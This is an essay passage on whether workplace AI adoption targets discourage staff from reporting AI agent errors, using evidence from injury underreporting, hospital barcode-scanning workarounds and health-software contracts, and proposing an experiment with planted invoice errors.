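Resentful employees can be good at finding real faults. WalkMe's chief executive, Dan Adika, told Fortune that workers who take pride in their jobs "will always find and show the flaws" in an AI tool. An employee who hopes an AI agent will fail has a strong reason to notice and report an error such as swapped digits on an invoice. The IT desk can compare the invoice with the order without knowing why the employee complained. Claims that a tool is slow or generally poor are harder to check, so exaggerating them would do more damage.

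Talk of sabotage may discourage honest reports of AI errors. In Writer's survey, 76 per cent of executives called employee sabotage a serious threat to their company's future. A manager who shares that view may see a complaint about the agent as sabotage. A clerk who expects that reaction has another reason to correct the agent's error without reporting it.

### An experiment that would test the link

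Surveys can record that people feel afraid, but not whether a target made them afraid or whether they then stayed silent. People also can't report errors they never noticed, so even if they answered honestly, a survey would miss the effect of a target that made them check less carefully. An employer could study both effects by randomly assigning targets and planting known errors.

Suppose a company has 40 billing teams of ten clerks, all using the same AI agent. It picks 20 teams at random and gives them a target for how much to use the agent, while the other 20 have no target. Over two months, each clerk receives six invoices in which researchers have changed an amount. If a clerk approves one of these, a program stops it before it reaches a customer. The clerks know that the company sometimes tests the agent this way, but not which invoices are tests.

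The share of planted errors that clerks correct shows how many they notice, and the share of corrected errors that they also report is the reporting rate. The target would have made clerks less careful if teams with a target corrected fewer errors but reported the same share of them, and less willing to report errors if those teams corrected just as many but reported fewer. The researchers would also have to interview some clerks afterwards, because a clerk might notice an error and approve it anyway.

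The researchers would need about 200 noticed errors in each group to detect a fall in the reporting rate from 20 to 10 per cent, if every report were independent. In practice, some people report almost everything and others nothing, and colleagues influence one another, so about 600 would be safer. Twenty teams would supply about that many if clerks noticed half of the planted errors.

The experiment at the education company shows that an employer can randomly assign compulsory AI use, although the researchers measured use and not error reports. A third group of teams could test a remedy. They would have the same target, but invoices done by hand would count towards it if the clerk documented why the agent got them wrong. If these teams reported as many errors as the teams without a target, the company could keep its target and still learn about the faults.

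## Injury reports under safety bonuses and production pressure

Until an employer runs such an experiment, the best measurements of how pressure affects reporting come from studies of workplace injuries. Researchers can ask workers in confidence how many accidents they had and how many they reported. They can also compare minor injuries with deaths, which are much harder to hide. The results are evidence about the second and third links in the argument, that pressure gives people more to lose by reporting a problem and that they then report fewer problems.

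### Bonuses for few injuries and pressure to produce

Rate-based safety programmes reward workers for having few reported injuries, for example with $100 after a year without one. The US Government Accountability Office's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) estimates that 22 per cent of American manufacturers with more than ten workers had such a programme in 2010. An injured worker can still earn the bonus by not reporting the injury. If the whole team loses its reward when one member reports an injury, colleagues also have a reason to discourage the report.

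Clients can add to the pressure. GAO estimates that, among manufacturers that did contract work, 38 per cent of those whose clients had asked for their injury rates before signing a contract had a rate-based programme, compared with 13 per cent of the others.

BP's refinery in Texas City also tied bonuses to low injury rates. In March 2005, an explosion there killed 15 workers and injured 180. An independent panel later found that workers had feared reprisals for reporting risky conditions. GAO cites this case as a reason for concern, but the case doesn't establish that the bonuses caused the fear or that silence caused the explosion.

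Under production pressure, by contrast, nobody offers money for a clean record. The employer wants more copper or a finished building, but reporting an injury interrupts the work and may annoy a foreman who is behind schedule. An AI adoption target is closer to production pressure than to a safety bonus, because the employer rewards output and doesn't mention reports. A clerk who reports a swapped digit loses time and perhaps the manager's goodwill, but no bonus. The AI equivalent of a safety bonus would be a prize for the team with the fewest AI incidents.

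Production pressure may also cause injuries. The accounting researchers Judson Caskey and Naim Bugra Ozel studied US companies that met or narrowly beat analysts' earnings forecasts. OHS Insider's *New Study Says Managers May Compromise Safety Due to Earnings Expectations* reports an injury rate roughly 12 per cent higher at these companies. Magelssen (2017) writes in *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study says* that companies may cut discretionary spending or push employees to produce more, and people then pay too little attention to safety. If the same pressure also discouraged injury reports, the true difference would be larger.

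### What miners and carpenters reported

*Pressure to produce = pressure to reduce accident reporting?* (Probst and Graso, 2013) surveyed 212 copper miners in the south-western United States. The miners had experienced an average of 2.84 accidents each and reported 0.49 of them, or about 17 per cent. Miners who felt more production pressure had more accidents but reported fewer of them.

The number of reported accidents would therefore have been a poor measure of which miners were safest. If one crew had 10 accidents and reported five, while a crew under more pressure had 50 and reported five, the company's records would show five accidents for each.

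Probst and Graso measured how much pressure miners felt, not what the mine had asked of them. Having several accidents may make a miner see the employer as more demanding, so some of the association could come from accidents increasing perceived pressure. The miners may also have misremembered their accidents, though they seem unlikely to have reported five out of six to the company and then forgotten doing so.

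Evidence from construction gives less support to the idea that rewards silence people. *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters* (Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues, 2013) reports an anonymous survey of 1,020 apprentices, 85 per cent of those approached, at three union training schools in and around St Louis and Chicago. The apprentices described the safety policies on their current site and estimated how often people there reported injuries. Fewer than half answered "always" or "most of the time", and over 30 per cent answered rarely or almost never.

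| Policy on the current site | Carpenters who said injuries were usually reported, where the policy applied | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Discipline, or threats of it, after an injury | 24% | 48% |
| Prizes for individuals without an injury | 56% | 45% |
| Prizes for crews with few reported injuries | 57% | 46% |
| Rewards for supervisors with few reported injuries | 47% | 47% |

Injury reporting was half as common where injured workers faced discipline, but slightly more common where workers could win prizes for avoiding injuries. Sites that offer prizes may also be more careful about safety in general, which could hide any harm the prizes do. Lipscomb and colleagues warn that their results are associations and don't prove that the programmes had no effect. Only about 70 carpenters worked on sites with discipline, and all of them estimated what their colleagues did.

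An employer that records an AI agent's mistake as user error and marks the employee down for it is doing something close to disciplining a worker after an injury. The evidence from carpenters suggests that this would discourage reports more than a prize for heavy AI use would.

The carpenters' comments suggest that pressure often has little to do with formal programmes. Of the 157 who wrote one, more mentioned the speed of work than anything else. Some feared for their jobs, including one who wrote, "There are a lot of other guys in line to replace you." Another described crews hiding injuries to get a bonus after 100 days, while one carpenter thought prizes were the only thing that made people more careful.

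### Comparing fatal accidents with the rest

Government records offer a way to detect underreporting without relying on memory, as surveys do. Recorded workplace accidents usually fall when unemployment rises. Work may become safer in a recession because people work fewer hours and employers hire fewer novices, or workers may hide injuries because they fear being laid off first. Boone and van Ours (2006) tried to distinguish between these explanations in *Are recessions good for workplace safety?*

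In their model, a worker reports an accident if

γ(α) ≥ V₁ − V₂

where α is the harm the worker suffered and γ(α) is the compensation for it, such as paid days off. V₁ is the value of the job to someone who has never reported an accident, and V₂ is its value to someone who has. The difference between them is the price of a report. It grows with unemployment, because a worker who loses the job will take longer to find another. The rule resembles the clerk's, with compensation in place of a possible fix. More serious accidents bring more compensation, so workers still report them when the price is high.

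Deaths are the hardest accidents to leave unreported, because the victim doesn't decide whether to report and the employer can hardly hide it. If recessions made work safer, both fatal and non-fatal accidents should fall, so if only non-fatal accidents fall, people are probably reporting fewer of them.

Boone and van Ours tested this with 314 annual observations from 16 OECD countries between 1975 and 2001. Their main equation was

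ln(a) = country effect + year effect + country trend + β · ln(u) + ε

where a is the accident rate, u is the unemployment rate and ε is the unexplained remainder. The first three terms allow for lasting differences between countries, events that affected all of them in a given year, and gradual changes within each. The coefficient β is roughly the percentage change in accidents when unemployment rises by 1 per cent of its level.

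If unemployment doubled from 5 to 10 per cent, recorded non-fatal accidents would fall by about 20 per cent (β = −0.32) and deaths by about 2 per cent (β = −0.03). The estimate for deaths is statistically indistinguishable from zero, but it is also less precise and is consistent with a β anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.09. Work may therefore have become somewhat safer, but probably not by enough to explain the whole fall in recorded non-fatal accidents.

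Two other results support the reporting explanation. In countries with generous unemployment benefits, where losing a job does workers less harm, the link between unemployment and non-fatal accidents was about half as strong. Fatal accidents became more common when more people worked in manufacturing and construction, so the fatal accident rate does respond to real danger.

The test assumes that a change in safety affects minor and fatal accidents about equally. A slower pace of work might prevent strained backs without preventing falls from roofs, and then non-fatal accidents would drop even if everyone reported honestly. Comparing countries is also risky. Around 1990 Ireland's recorded rate of non-fatal accidents was less than a twentieth of Spain's, but its fatal rate was about half of Spain's. The gap arose partly because Ireland counted only injuries that kept people off work for at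 least four days.

*Recessions are bad for workplace safety* (Boone, van Ours and colleagues, 2011) followed 205,170 male manual workers at large Austrian manufacturers. Workers who had reported an accident in the past year were 0.15 percentage points more likely to lose their job in any given month, an increase equal to about a fifth of the average risk. Workers' fear of losing their jobs for reporting therefore had some basis. When a firm was laying off more people, reports of moderate accidents fell, but reports of severe accidents (those that led to a hospital stay, a disability pension or death) did not.

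In Austria, a rise of one standard deviation in a firm's dismissal rate cut reports of moderate accidents by only about 2 per cent. An employer with an AI adoption target could run the first half of this analysis on its own records, by checking whether people who reported AI faults later received worse performance ratings than similar colleagues. This would directly estimate the harm to their standing, whereas surveys of AI users can only collect people's own accounts of it.

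GAO describes a study of a large American retail chain that found evidence that drug tests after accidents discouraged employees from reporting relatively minor injuries they could easily hide.

### The same comparison for AI failures

Suppose a factory introduces a safety bonus. In the year before, it recorded 400 minor injuries and 20 severe ones, and in the year after, 280 minor injuries and 20 severe ones. If the real mix of minor and severe injuries has stayed the same, and people report all the severe ones, the change in the reporting rate for minor injuries is

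(280 / 400) ÷ (20 / 20) = 0.7

Workers are reporting minor injuries only 70 per cent as often as before. If the factory had instead become 30 per cent safer, it should have had about 14 severe injuries, and the result would have been 1.

But 20 severe injuries is a small number. Even if the factory had become 30 per cent safer, it would still have about an 8 per cent chance of recording 20 or more. Ten factories with the same figures would have 200 severe injuries between them instead of the expected 140, which is far too many to explain by chance.

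For AI, a minor failure would be one that the user can fix without telling anyone, such as a swapped digit on an unsent invoice. A severe failure would be one that others discover even if the user doesn't report it, because a website goes down or a customer complains. In the earlier billing office example, reports fell from 60 to about 53 in a month while real use more than doubled. Suppose also that one in ten of the errors that clerks miss leads to a customer complaint.

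| Per 1,000 real uses of the agent | Before the target | After the target |
|---|---|---|
| Actual failures | 50 | 50 |
| Error reports from clerks | 6 | 2.5 |
| Complaints from customers | 2 | 2.5 |

A manager who saw only the clerks' reports might think that the agent made 58 per cent fewer mistakes. If so, complaints should have fallen from 2 to about 0.8, but they have risen because hurried clerks let more wrong invoices through. The manager would therefore know not to credit the agent with an improvement, but still couldn't tell how many of the missing reports were for errors that clerks overlooked and how many were for errors they corrected without reporting.

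The mix of minor and severe failures is less stable for AI than for factory work. A software update might remove common small mistakes and leave rare, damaging ones. A company might also let an agent change live systems that it could previously only read, so the same misunderstanding would do more harm. The comparison works best when the model and its permissions stay the same and only the target changes. Even then, severe failures have to be recorded as AI failures, and at Amazon it was disputed whether they were.

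Complaints are useful here because customers have their own reasons to write in. Doctors' calls to a Dutch poisons centre are useful for a similar reason. *Acute occupational exposures reported to the Dutch Poisons Information Center* explains that most countries require employers to report deaths, hospital stays and permanent injuries, so authorities monitor severe incidents well. They often don't hear about minor incidents, although these can precede major ones. The poisons centre learns of many minor cases because family doctors phone for advice on treating them.

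### Whether safety bonuses prevent injuries

Researchers know little about how the bonuses themselves affect reporting. GAO found 26 relevant studies from 2001 to 2011. Six of them evaluated incentive programmes, and two of those six looked at reporting. Neither found an effect. One concerned behaviour-based programmes, which reward people for actions such as suggesting a safety improvement. The other studied rate-based bonuses, but it relied on nurses' impressions of how often people reported injuries. Several of the more than 50 experts and industry officials GAO interviewed believed that rate-based bonuses discourage reports, especially when the reward is large and the injury is easy to hide.

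Three of the six studies found lower injury rates under incentive programmes. Two of them combined rate-based and behaviour-based programmes, so it is unclear which kind helped. The third, a 2002 study by Hinze, found that behaviour-based programmes reduced the injury rate and rate-based ones had no effect. None of the three measured how much the programmes changed reporting, so some of the improvement may have come from workers reporting fewer of their injuries.

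A large university building project in Colorado provides better evidence that rewarding low injury numbers can coexist with honest reporting. Lipscomb and colleagues describe how the site rewarded workers and supervisors for low injury numbers, but also removed hazards where it could and penalised people who failed to report an injury. It recorded many minor injuries and very few serious ones, the opposite of what one would expect if people were hiding minor injuries. However, this was only one site, and it used several measures at once.

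Underreporting is common with or without bonuses. Kyung, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Underreporting of workers’ injuries or illnesses and contributing factors*, reviewed 20 American studies in which 20 to 91 per cent of workers had not reported an injury or illness. The range is wide partly because the studies used different measures. The lowest figure is for carpenters who had never told an employer about any injury, and the highest is for nursing-home workers with back pain who had not claimed compensation. Workers’ reasons included fear, the time and effort of reporting, doubt about what a report would achieve, and a belief that the injury was minor or part of the job.

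Lack of time can deter people from reporting more than fear does. *Evaluation of underreporting occupational accidents among workers who handle laboratory animals* cites a survey of trainee surgeons in the United States who had injured themselves with needles or other sharp instruments. Lack of time was the most common reason for not reporting, given by 80.3 per cent. About a quarter mentioned the stigma attached to such accidents, and 7.5 per cent mentioned pressure to stay silent. If AI users resemble these surgeons, an adoption target would discourage reports mainly by taking up their time, and a form that takes thirty seconds might help more than a promise not to punish anyone for using it.

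### How the US regulator changed its position

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator, uses employers' injury records to help decide which sites to inspect, so a site where workers hide their injuries may escape its attention. In May 2016, OSHA published *Improve Tracking of Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, a rule that prohibited employers from retaliating against workers who reported an injury or illness.

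The rule also required employers to have a reasonable procedure for reporting injuries. A procedure fails this test if it would discourage a reasonable employee from reporting an injury accurately, according to the wording quoted in *OSHA's Revised Recordkeeping Rule* (2016), a commentary by the law firm Venable. In an explanation reproduced by the legal publisher JD Supra, the regulator accepted that an incentive programme was not necessarily harmful but warned that a badly designed one could suppress reports without making anyone safer.

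In October 2018, under a new administration, OSHA issued a memo stating that the rule did not prohibit safety incentive programmes (OSHA, 2018). An employer could even withhold a bonus because of a reported injury, provided it had taken adequate precautions to ensure that employees felt free to report. Companies that sell rewards and prizes had an interest in how OSHA applied the rule, and their trade body called the memo "surprising", as Occupational Health & Safety's *Incentive Federation Welcomes New OSHA Clarification* (2018) reports.

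OSHA added that a statement encouraging reports and promising no retaliation might not be enough, particularly when a worker stood to lose a substantial reward. It suggested three measures that would probably offset the pressure:

- rewards for identifying unsafe conditions
- training on the right to report and the ban on retaliation
- an accurate way to evaluate whether employees are willing to report

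The rule covers injuries and illnesses, so it does not protect a clerk who reports a swapped digit. But an employer with an AI adoption target could adopt all three measures by counting a documented AI fault towards the target, teaching staff how to report one, and planting a few errors to see whether staff report them. Amazon's message that an AI tool's failure to help is "a finding, not a failing" partly covers the second measure. By OSHA's reasoning, such a message may not be enough on its own while managers still watch for employees who rarely use AI.

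An employer can also look for departments that report too little. *Why Workers Hesitate to Report Their Work-Related Musculoskeletal Symptoms*, about a Korean semiconductor company, notes that the company's clinic was managing 445 workers with serious pain, far fewer than a survey of employees suggested. It recommends investigating any department with unusually few cases as well as any with unusually many. A team that uses an AI agent all day and never reports a fault is worth investigating for the same reason.

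*Effectiveness of employer financial incentives in reducing time to report worker injury* describes a South Australian scheme that, from January 2009, gave employers a rebate if they lodged an injured worker's compensation claim within two working days of learning about the injury. The rebate was on their insurance excess, the part of a claim they would otherwise pay themselves, and could be worth more than 2,000 Australian dollars a week for two weeks. Because the deadline depended on when the employer learned of the injury, the rebate gave managers a reason to pass on reports but gave workers no direct reason to make them. A similar payment for reporting AI faults would help where managers hold back complaints from clerks, but not where the clerks never complain.

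### How an AI error differs from an injury

An injured worker who needs treatment or paid time off has to report the injury to get them through the employer. A clerk who reports that an AI tool swapped a digit gets only the chance that someone will fix it. This suggests that people would report an even smaller share of AI errors than of injuries. But an injury can make a worker look careless or accident-prone, while an AI error reflects mainly on the tool, unless the employer blames the user. Fear of reporting may therefore matter less for AI errors than it did for the Austrian workers' injuries.

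The larger difference is that injured workers usually know they are hurt. Probst and Graso could ask miners how many accidents they had experienced and compare the answer with the number they had reported. Billing clerks can't count the errors they overlooked, so if a target made them check less carefully, they could still report the same share of the errors they noticed while many more wrong invoices went out. Injury studies offer little guidance on how large that effect might be.

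Severe AI errors can go unnoticed too. If an AI tool wrongly rates a customer as a poor credit risk, the customer may be refused a loan without learning why, and neither the customer nor the clerk will complain. The employer then has no equivalent of the fatal-accident count, so it would have to check a random sample of the tool's decisions to find out how often this happens.

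## Hospital barcode scanning and subsidised electronic records

Hospitals introduced bedside barcode scanners to catch mistakes such as giving a patient someone else's pill, and many now have a target for how often nurses use them. A scanning target is more like an AI adoption target than a safety bonus is, because the employer measures the use of a tool. But a nurse who avoids the scanner skips a safety check, whereas a clerk who avoids an unreliable AI agent may prevent an error.

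### What scanning checks, and the 95 per cent standard

The nurse logs in by scanning a badge, collects the medicines and compares their labels with the patient's electronic medication record. The nurse then scans the barcodes on each medicine and the patient's wristband, gives the medicine and records the dose. If the patient, drug, dose or time doesn't match the doctor's order, the computer raises an alert. The nurse can correct the mistake, or override the alert and enter a reason. Nurses also use the override when a barcode won't scan.

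The Leapfrog Group, an American non-profit that publishes hospital safety ratings, has a widely used standard for barcode scanning. Its *Factsheet* (2026) requires a hospital to have a scanning system in all its surgical, intensive-care, labour and similar units, and to have nurses there scan both patient and medicine for 95 per cent of bedside doses. The share of graded hospitals meeting the standard rose from 47 per cent in 2018 to 93 per cent in 2025, according to the group's *New Leapfrog Hospital Safety Grades Show Significant Improvement in Patient Safety Nationwide*. Without a comparison group, it is unclear how much of that rise the ratings caused.

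Hospitals have good reason to want nurses to scan barcodes. In a 2010 study by Eric Poon and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, observers watched nurses give about 14,000 doses at a large American teaching hospital, on units with and without barcode scanning. Leaving aside doses given early or late, nurses made errors in 11.5 per cent of doses without scanning and 6.8 per cent with it, a reduction of about 41 per cent. Errors that could have harmed the patient were about half as common with scanning, at 1.6 per cent of doses compared with 3.1 per cent.

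Observers counted these errors by comparing what nurses did with what doctors had ordered, so the drop can't have come from nurses reporting less. But the hospital introduced electronic medication records at the same time as the scanners, so some of the improvement may be due to the records. Nurses still made about 68 errors per 1,000 doses after the change.

### Fifteen workarounds and their causes

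For *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008), Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues studied five American hospitals between 2003 and 2006. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, attended meetings and read override logs. They identified 15 types of workaround.

Seven of these leave out a step, such as scanning the patient or getting a second nurse to check a high-risk drug. In one, the nurse does the steps out of order, recording a dose as given before the patient has swallowed it. In the other seven, nurses do something the procedure doesn't allow, such as scanning one packet several times instead of each packet once, or muting the alarms so as not to disturb patients. Some nurses printed extra copies of patients' wristband barcodes and attached them to doorjambs, carts and supply cupboards, or wore them on their sleeves.

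Koppel and colleagues list 31 probable causes of workarounds, most of them mundane. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands. Batteries died, carts were too big for the patient's room, and some medicines were refrigerated far from the scanner. Some barcodes were unreadable because they had labels stuck over them reminding staff to scan. The researchers found no malice, and point out that a workaround can be in the patient's interest, as when a nurse gives an urgent drug without stopping to scan it.

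In December 2005, nurses at four of the hospitals used an override for 10.3 per cent of 307,698 doses and for 4.2 per cent of 142,203 patient checks, each of which could cover several medicines. About 60 per cent of the patient overrides involved a missing or unreadable wristband, and another 22 per cent involved dead batteries or other equipment failures. A manager could act on those reasons by printing stronger wristbands or buying batteries, and one hospital system replaced the batteries in all its machines.

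The reasons nurses gave for medication overrides were less useful. In 77 per cent of overrides, the nurse reported only that the barcode wouldn't scan, which could mean a bad label, a bad scanner or a nurse in a hurry. Even so, logging an override takes the nurse a few seconds and records many failures that nobody would have reported to the IT department.

The scanners also caught many mistakes. Over a year at the same four hospitals, nurses apparently switched to a different medicine or patient in response to 23,828 alerts, nearly four for every 1,000 scans. A hospital that abandoned scanning because of the workarounds would lose that protection.

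### How a copied barcode meets the target and defeats the check

Suppose a nurse has pills for Mr Adams but walks to Mr Brown's bed by mistake. If the nurse scans Mr Brown's wristband, the computer raises an alert because the pills are for another patient. If the nurse has already scanned a copy of Mr Adams's barcode at the nursing station, the barcodes match, so no alert sounds and Mr Brown gets the pills. The record then shows two successful scans and a correct dose for Mr Adams.

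With the copy, the computer can still detect that a drug or dose differs from Mr Adams's order, but it can no longer confirm that Mr Adams is the person taking the pills. Scanning one packet four times hides any wrong tablet among the other three. Patient Safety Solutions' *Barcoding Better Not So Fast* (2021), a newsletter on medical safety, describes a nurse who found a smudged medicine label and copied a clean one from the hospital's ordering software, so the scanner compared the order with itself instead of with the medicine.

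The invented figures below compare two wards that each give 1,000 doses, on the assumption that all the medicine barcodes scan properly.

| | Ward that overrides | Ward that keeps copies |
|---|---|---|
| Scans of the patient's own wristband | 900 | 700 |
| Scans of a copied wristband | 0 | 270 |
| Overrides with a reason | 100 | 30 |
| Score on the scanning target | 90% | 97% |
| Doses with a real identity check | 90% | 70% |

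The ward that keeps copies passes the 95 per cent standard, while the other ward fails even though its nurses check identity more often. The passing ward also gives the hospital 70 fewer explanations of why scanning didn't work. When a target counts overrides as failures, nurses have a reason to switch from a workaround that is recorded to one that isn't. The same problem can arise when self-driving cars are scored on how often humans take over.

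The hospitals that Koppel and colleagues studied would probably have missed a 95 per cent target, since nurses overrode the medicine scan for about one dose in ten. To reach it, they would have had to eliminate more than half of those overrides. Managers could do that by fixing labels and scanners, which is the purpose of a target, or nurses could do it by scanning copied barcodes, at no expense to the hospital. The study provides no evidence on which of these a target would produce, because it didn't examine a scanning target and the nurses were copying barcodes to save time and effort.

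Observation gives a much higher estimate of workarounds than override logs do. Van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues (2020), in *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, had observers accompany 272 nurses in four Dutch hospitals. The nurses knew someone was watching but not what the observers were recording. The nurses used at least one workaround in 62.7 per cent of 5,793 doses, most commonly a departure from procedure such as not scanning at all. The hospitals and definitions differ from the American ones, so we can't treat the gap between 10 and 63 per cent as a measure of what logs miss. But observers can see workarounds that override logs don't record, such as a barcode taped to a doorjamb.

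Workload was the strongest factor in the Dutch study. On wards with at least six patients per nurse, the odds of a workaround were 5.6 times as high as on wards with five or fewer. If nurses on the quieter wards used workarounds for half their doses, nurses on the busier ones would use them for about 85 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2.9 to 10.8, but even the lower figure is large. Nurses' experience made no significant difference.

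*Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2018), an earlier paper from the same project, found more medication errors where nurses used workarounds. Overwork could contribute to both, so the workarounds may not have caused all of the additional errors. If a hospital enforced scanning without hiring more nurses, its staff might just use faster workarounds.

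To allow for this, the Leapfrog Group's standard also requires at least six of eight practices for preventing workarounds, which include watching nurses use the scanners and telling them how the hospital has resolved the problems they raised. An observer can notice the copied wristbands that raise a ward's score. A hospital could also search its logs for times when a nurse appears to have scanned the wristbands of two patients in different rooms within a few seconds of each other.

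An employer with an AI adoption target could do the equivalent by occasionally sitting with clerks to see whether they check the agent's invoices before approving them. The employer would also see which jobs the clerks do without the agent, as many workers in the AI surveys sometimes do.

### What the subsidy for electronic records achieved

Hospitals can also face pressure to adopt a technology. The Health Information Technology for Economic and Clinical Health Act of 2009 (HITECH) paid American hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic health records. American Hospital Association (2017) puts the programme's size at $27 billion. To collect the money, a hospital had to use approved software in specified ways, and from 2015 the federal insurance programme Medicare cut payments to hospitals that didn't.

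The health-policy researcher Julia Adler-Milstein and a Harvard colleague estimated the subsidy's effect in a 2017 *Health Affairs* paper. They compared eligible hospitals with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. The sample included 4,268 eligible and 851 ineligible hospitals, followed from 2008 to 2015, according to Relias Media's *HITECH Incentives Made a Difference in Hospital EHR Adoption* (2017).

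| Average annual rise in adoption | Before the payments | After they began | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible hospitals | 3.2 points | 14.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Ineligible hospitals | 0.1 points | 3.3 points | 3.2 points |

Subtracting the second change from the first gives 7.8 percentage points a year, or 7.9 in the published estimate, which uses unrounded figures. The Hong Kong economists used the same method on the AI query quota. General and psychiatric hospitals have different uses for software, so their adoption might have accelerated at different rates even without the subsidy, but the gap is large and lasted for years. According to the University of Michigan's *Program that paid hospitals to adopt electronic records delivers dramatic results* (2017), Adler-Milstein suggested that governments might use such incentives more widely where markets fail.

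The study is strong evidence that money changes whether hospitals adopt the software, but it didn't count how often doctors and nurses found faults in it or told anyone about them.

### Contracts that restricted talk about faults

Many hospitals that bought electronic records systems signed contracts that limited what they could disclose about the software. In 2009 Ross Koppel, who had led the barcode study, and David Kreda described the terms in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*. Confidentiality clauses could stop a hospital from showing outsiders a screen that had misled its doctors. "Hold harmless" clauses protected the vendor from liability for harm to patients, even when its software was at fault, on the theory that trained clinicians should catch the software's mistakes.

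Under such a contract, a hospital could generally still tell the vendor about a fault, but it might not be able to warn other hospitals that used the same software or show researchers what had gone wrong. In the billing example, the wholesaler could tell the provider about the swapped digits, but other customers would have to find them themselves. If the provider was slow to fix the fault, nobody outside could put pressure on it.

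The Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health, concluded in its 2011 report *Health IT and Patient Safety* that nobody knew how much harm health software was causing, partly because contracts kept users from sharing what they knew. It recommended that the federal health department do what it could to ensure that vendors let customers share safety information freely, including screenshots. It also proposed requiring vendors to report deaths, serious injuries and unsafe conditions linked to their products. Users would report voluntarily and in confidence, without punishment, and an independent federal body would investigate.

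In 2015 Politico obtained 11 contracts between hospitals and large vendors and found that all but one still had clauses that could keep safety information from the public. In December 2016 Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act, which bars developers of federally certified health software from restricting what customers say about its usability, its security or their experience of using it. A 2020 federal rule put this ban into effect and forbids developers to enforce older clauses that conflict with it. The rule gives the strongest protection to reports made to government agencies and patient-safety organisations about hazards. Developers may still impose some narrow limits, for example on disclosing parts of the software that users never see.

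The subsidy is not to blame for these contracts' restrictions on discussing software faults. Koppel and Kreda described the clauses before the first payments went out, and a hospital that bought the software with its own money could have signed the same terms. Congress later banned the clauses without asking hospitals to give up electronic records. A government or an employer can therefore promote a technology while protecting open discussion of its faults.

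The subsidy may still have made the contracts more harmful. It brought in thousands of customers within a few years, so more hospitals came under the clauses, and those hurrying to qualify for payments had less time to negotiate them. Measuring that effect would require comparing subsidised hospitals that had signed such clauses with those that hadn't, and no known study does this. For an employer buying an AI agent, the practical step is to read the confidentiality terms before setting a target for its use. Koppel and colleagues gave hospitals related advice in 2008, recommending contracts that oblige vendors to fix the technical problems behind false alerts and overrides.

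### Nurses who solve the problem and tell nobody

Even where no contract restricts reporting, people may tell no one about most of the faults they find. For *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003), observers followed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours. Eight of the hospitals had a reputation for excellent nursing. Of the 194 failures the nurses ran into, 28 were errors and 166 were problems such as missing medicines, broken equipment or wrong information.

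Nurses dealt with 93 per cent of the problems on the spot and told nobody who could prevent a recurrence. One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit, along with extra sets for her colleagues. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen and the people who supplied it did not learn of the shortage. Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes of an eight-hour shift coping with such failures.

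The remaining 7 per cent is a generous count, because it includes any attempt to tell someone who might act on the problem. In one case, an intensive-care nurse had left a sleeping child on a specialised bed that her unit needed back. A cancer nurse returned the bed and rang the intensive-care manager to explain the mistake, beginning with "I don't want to get anyone in trouble". Observers may have missed some conversations after they left, but probably not enough to change the overall finding.

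The researchers don't blame this on laziness or lack of skill. Nurses stayed late without pay and skipped breaks. Of the nine nurses who discussed getting round obstacles by themselves, seven found it gratifying, and about 70 per cent of the interviewed nurses thought their manager expected it. Hospitals also left nurses little spare time and few managers to turn to. Managers were more likely to hear about problems when they were physically present on a unit.

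The earlier rule for when a user reports a failure weighs the value of a fix against the time and risk of reporting, but it leaves out pride in coping. A clerk who spots a swapped digit and corrects it in ten seconds has done the job well and may feel good about it. Part of the benefit of a report would also go to colleagues on other shifts, so the clerk has less reason to spend ten minutes writing one. These nurses were not under pressure to use a particular tool, and most of their problems were not the fault of anyone in the room, yet they raised very few of them. Removing an AI target therefore probably wouldn't make reports plentiful.

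Tucker and Edmondson suggest that managers should value a "noisy complainer", who fixes the immediate problem and also tells the department responsible. They warn that when managers hear nothing about failures, it is probably because the managers aren't available or receptive enough.

### Why better-led units recorded more errors

A high count of errors can come from a good system, just as silence can conceal a bad one. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Edmondson (1996) expected hospital units with better leadership to make fewer drug errors. Investigators looked for errors in eight units over six months by reviewing patients' charts, visiting every day and collecting confidential reports. Separately, 159 nurses, doctors and pharmacists answered a survey about their unit.

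The units with the best-rated managers had the most recorded errors. The correlation between error rates and ratings of the nurse manager's coaching was 0.74, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Rates across the eight units ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors and potential errors per 1,000 patient days.

Edmondson's explanation is that staff in units with good managers were more willing to discuss errors, so investigators found more of them. A second researcher, who knew neither the survey results nor the error rates, spent time in each unit and ranked them by openness. The more open units had higher detected error rates, with one unit out of order. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

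Two further results support this reading. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors that investigators knew about only from voluntary reports, and 0.31 for errors they had also found in patients' charts. Harmful drug reactions that involved no mistake were unrelated to leadership, so the better-led units don't seem to have had patients who were more prone to bad reactions.

With only eight units, however, the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. Edmondson acknowledges that the study cannot separate the errors people made from the errors investigators detected, so the open units may have made somewhat more mistakes than the others, or somewhat fewer.

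A rise in error reports can be good news. Suppose a ward makes 40 drug errors in a month and staff report 10. A new manager stops blaming people and uses their reports to fix a confusing label. The next month the ward makes 30 errors and staff report 21. A hospital that judged managers by reported errors would penalise this manager, and others would learn to discourage reports.

AI adoption targets might reduce the reporting of AI failures even if nobody tells staff to lie. *Nurses' workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a review of research, cites a study of nurses who got round the duty to report errors by redefining what counted as an error. A billing office could similarly treat a wrong amount as part of normal drafting if a clerk corrects it before sending the invoice.

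More reports can also mean that the tool has got worse. But if clerks report more wrong invoices and a random check of finished invoices finds no more errors than before, the clerks are probably catching or reporting a larger share of the errors.

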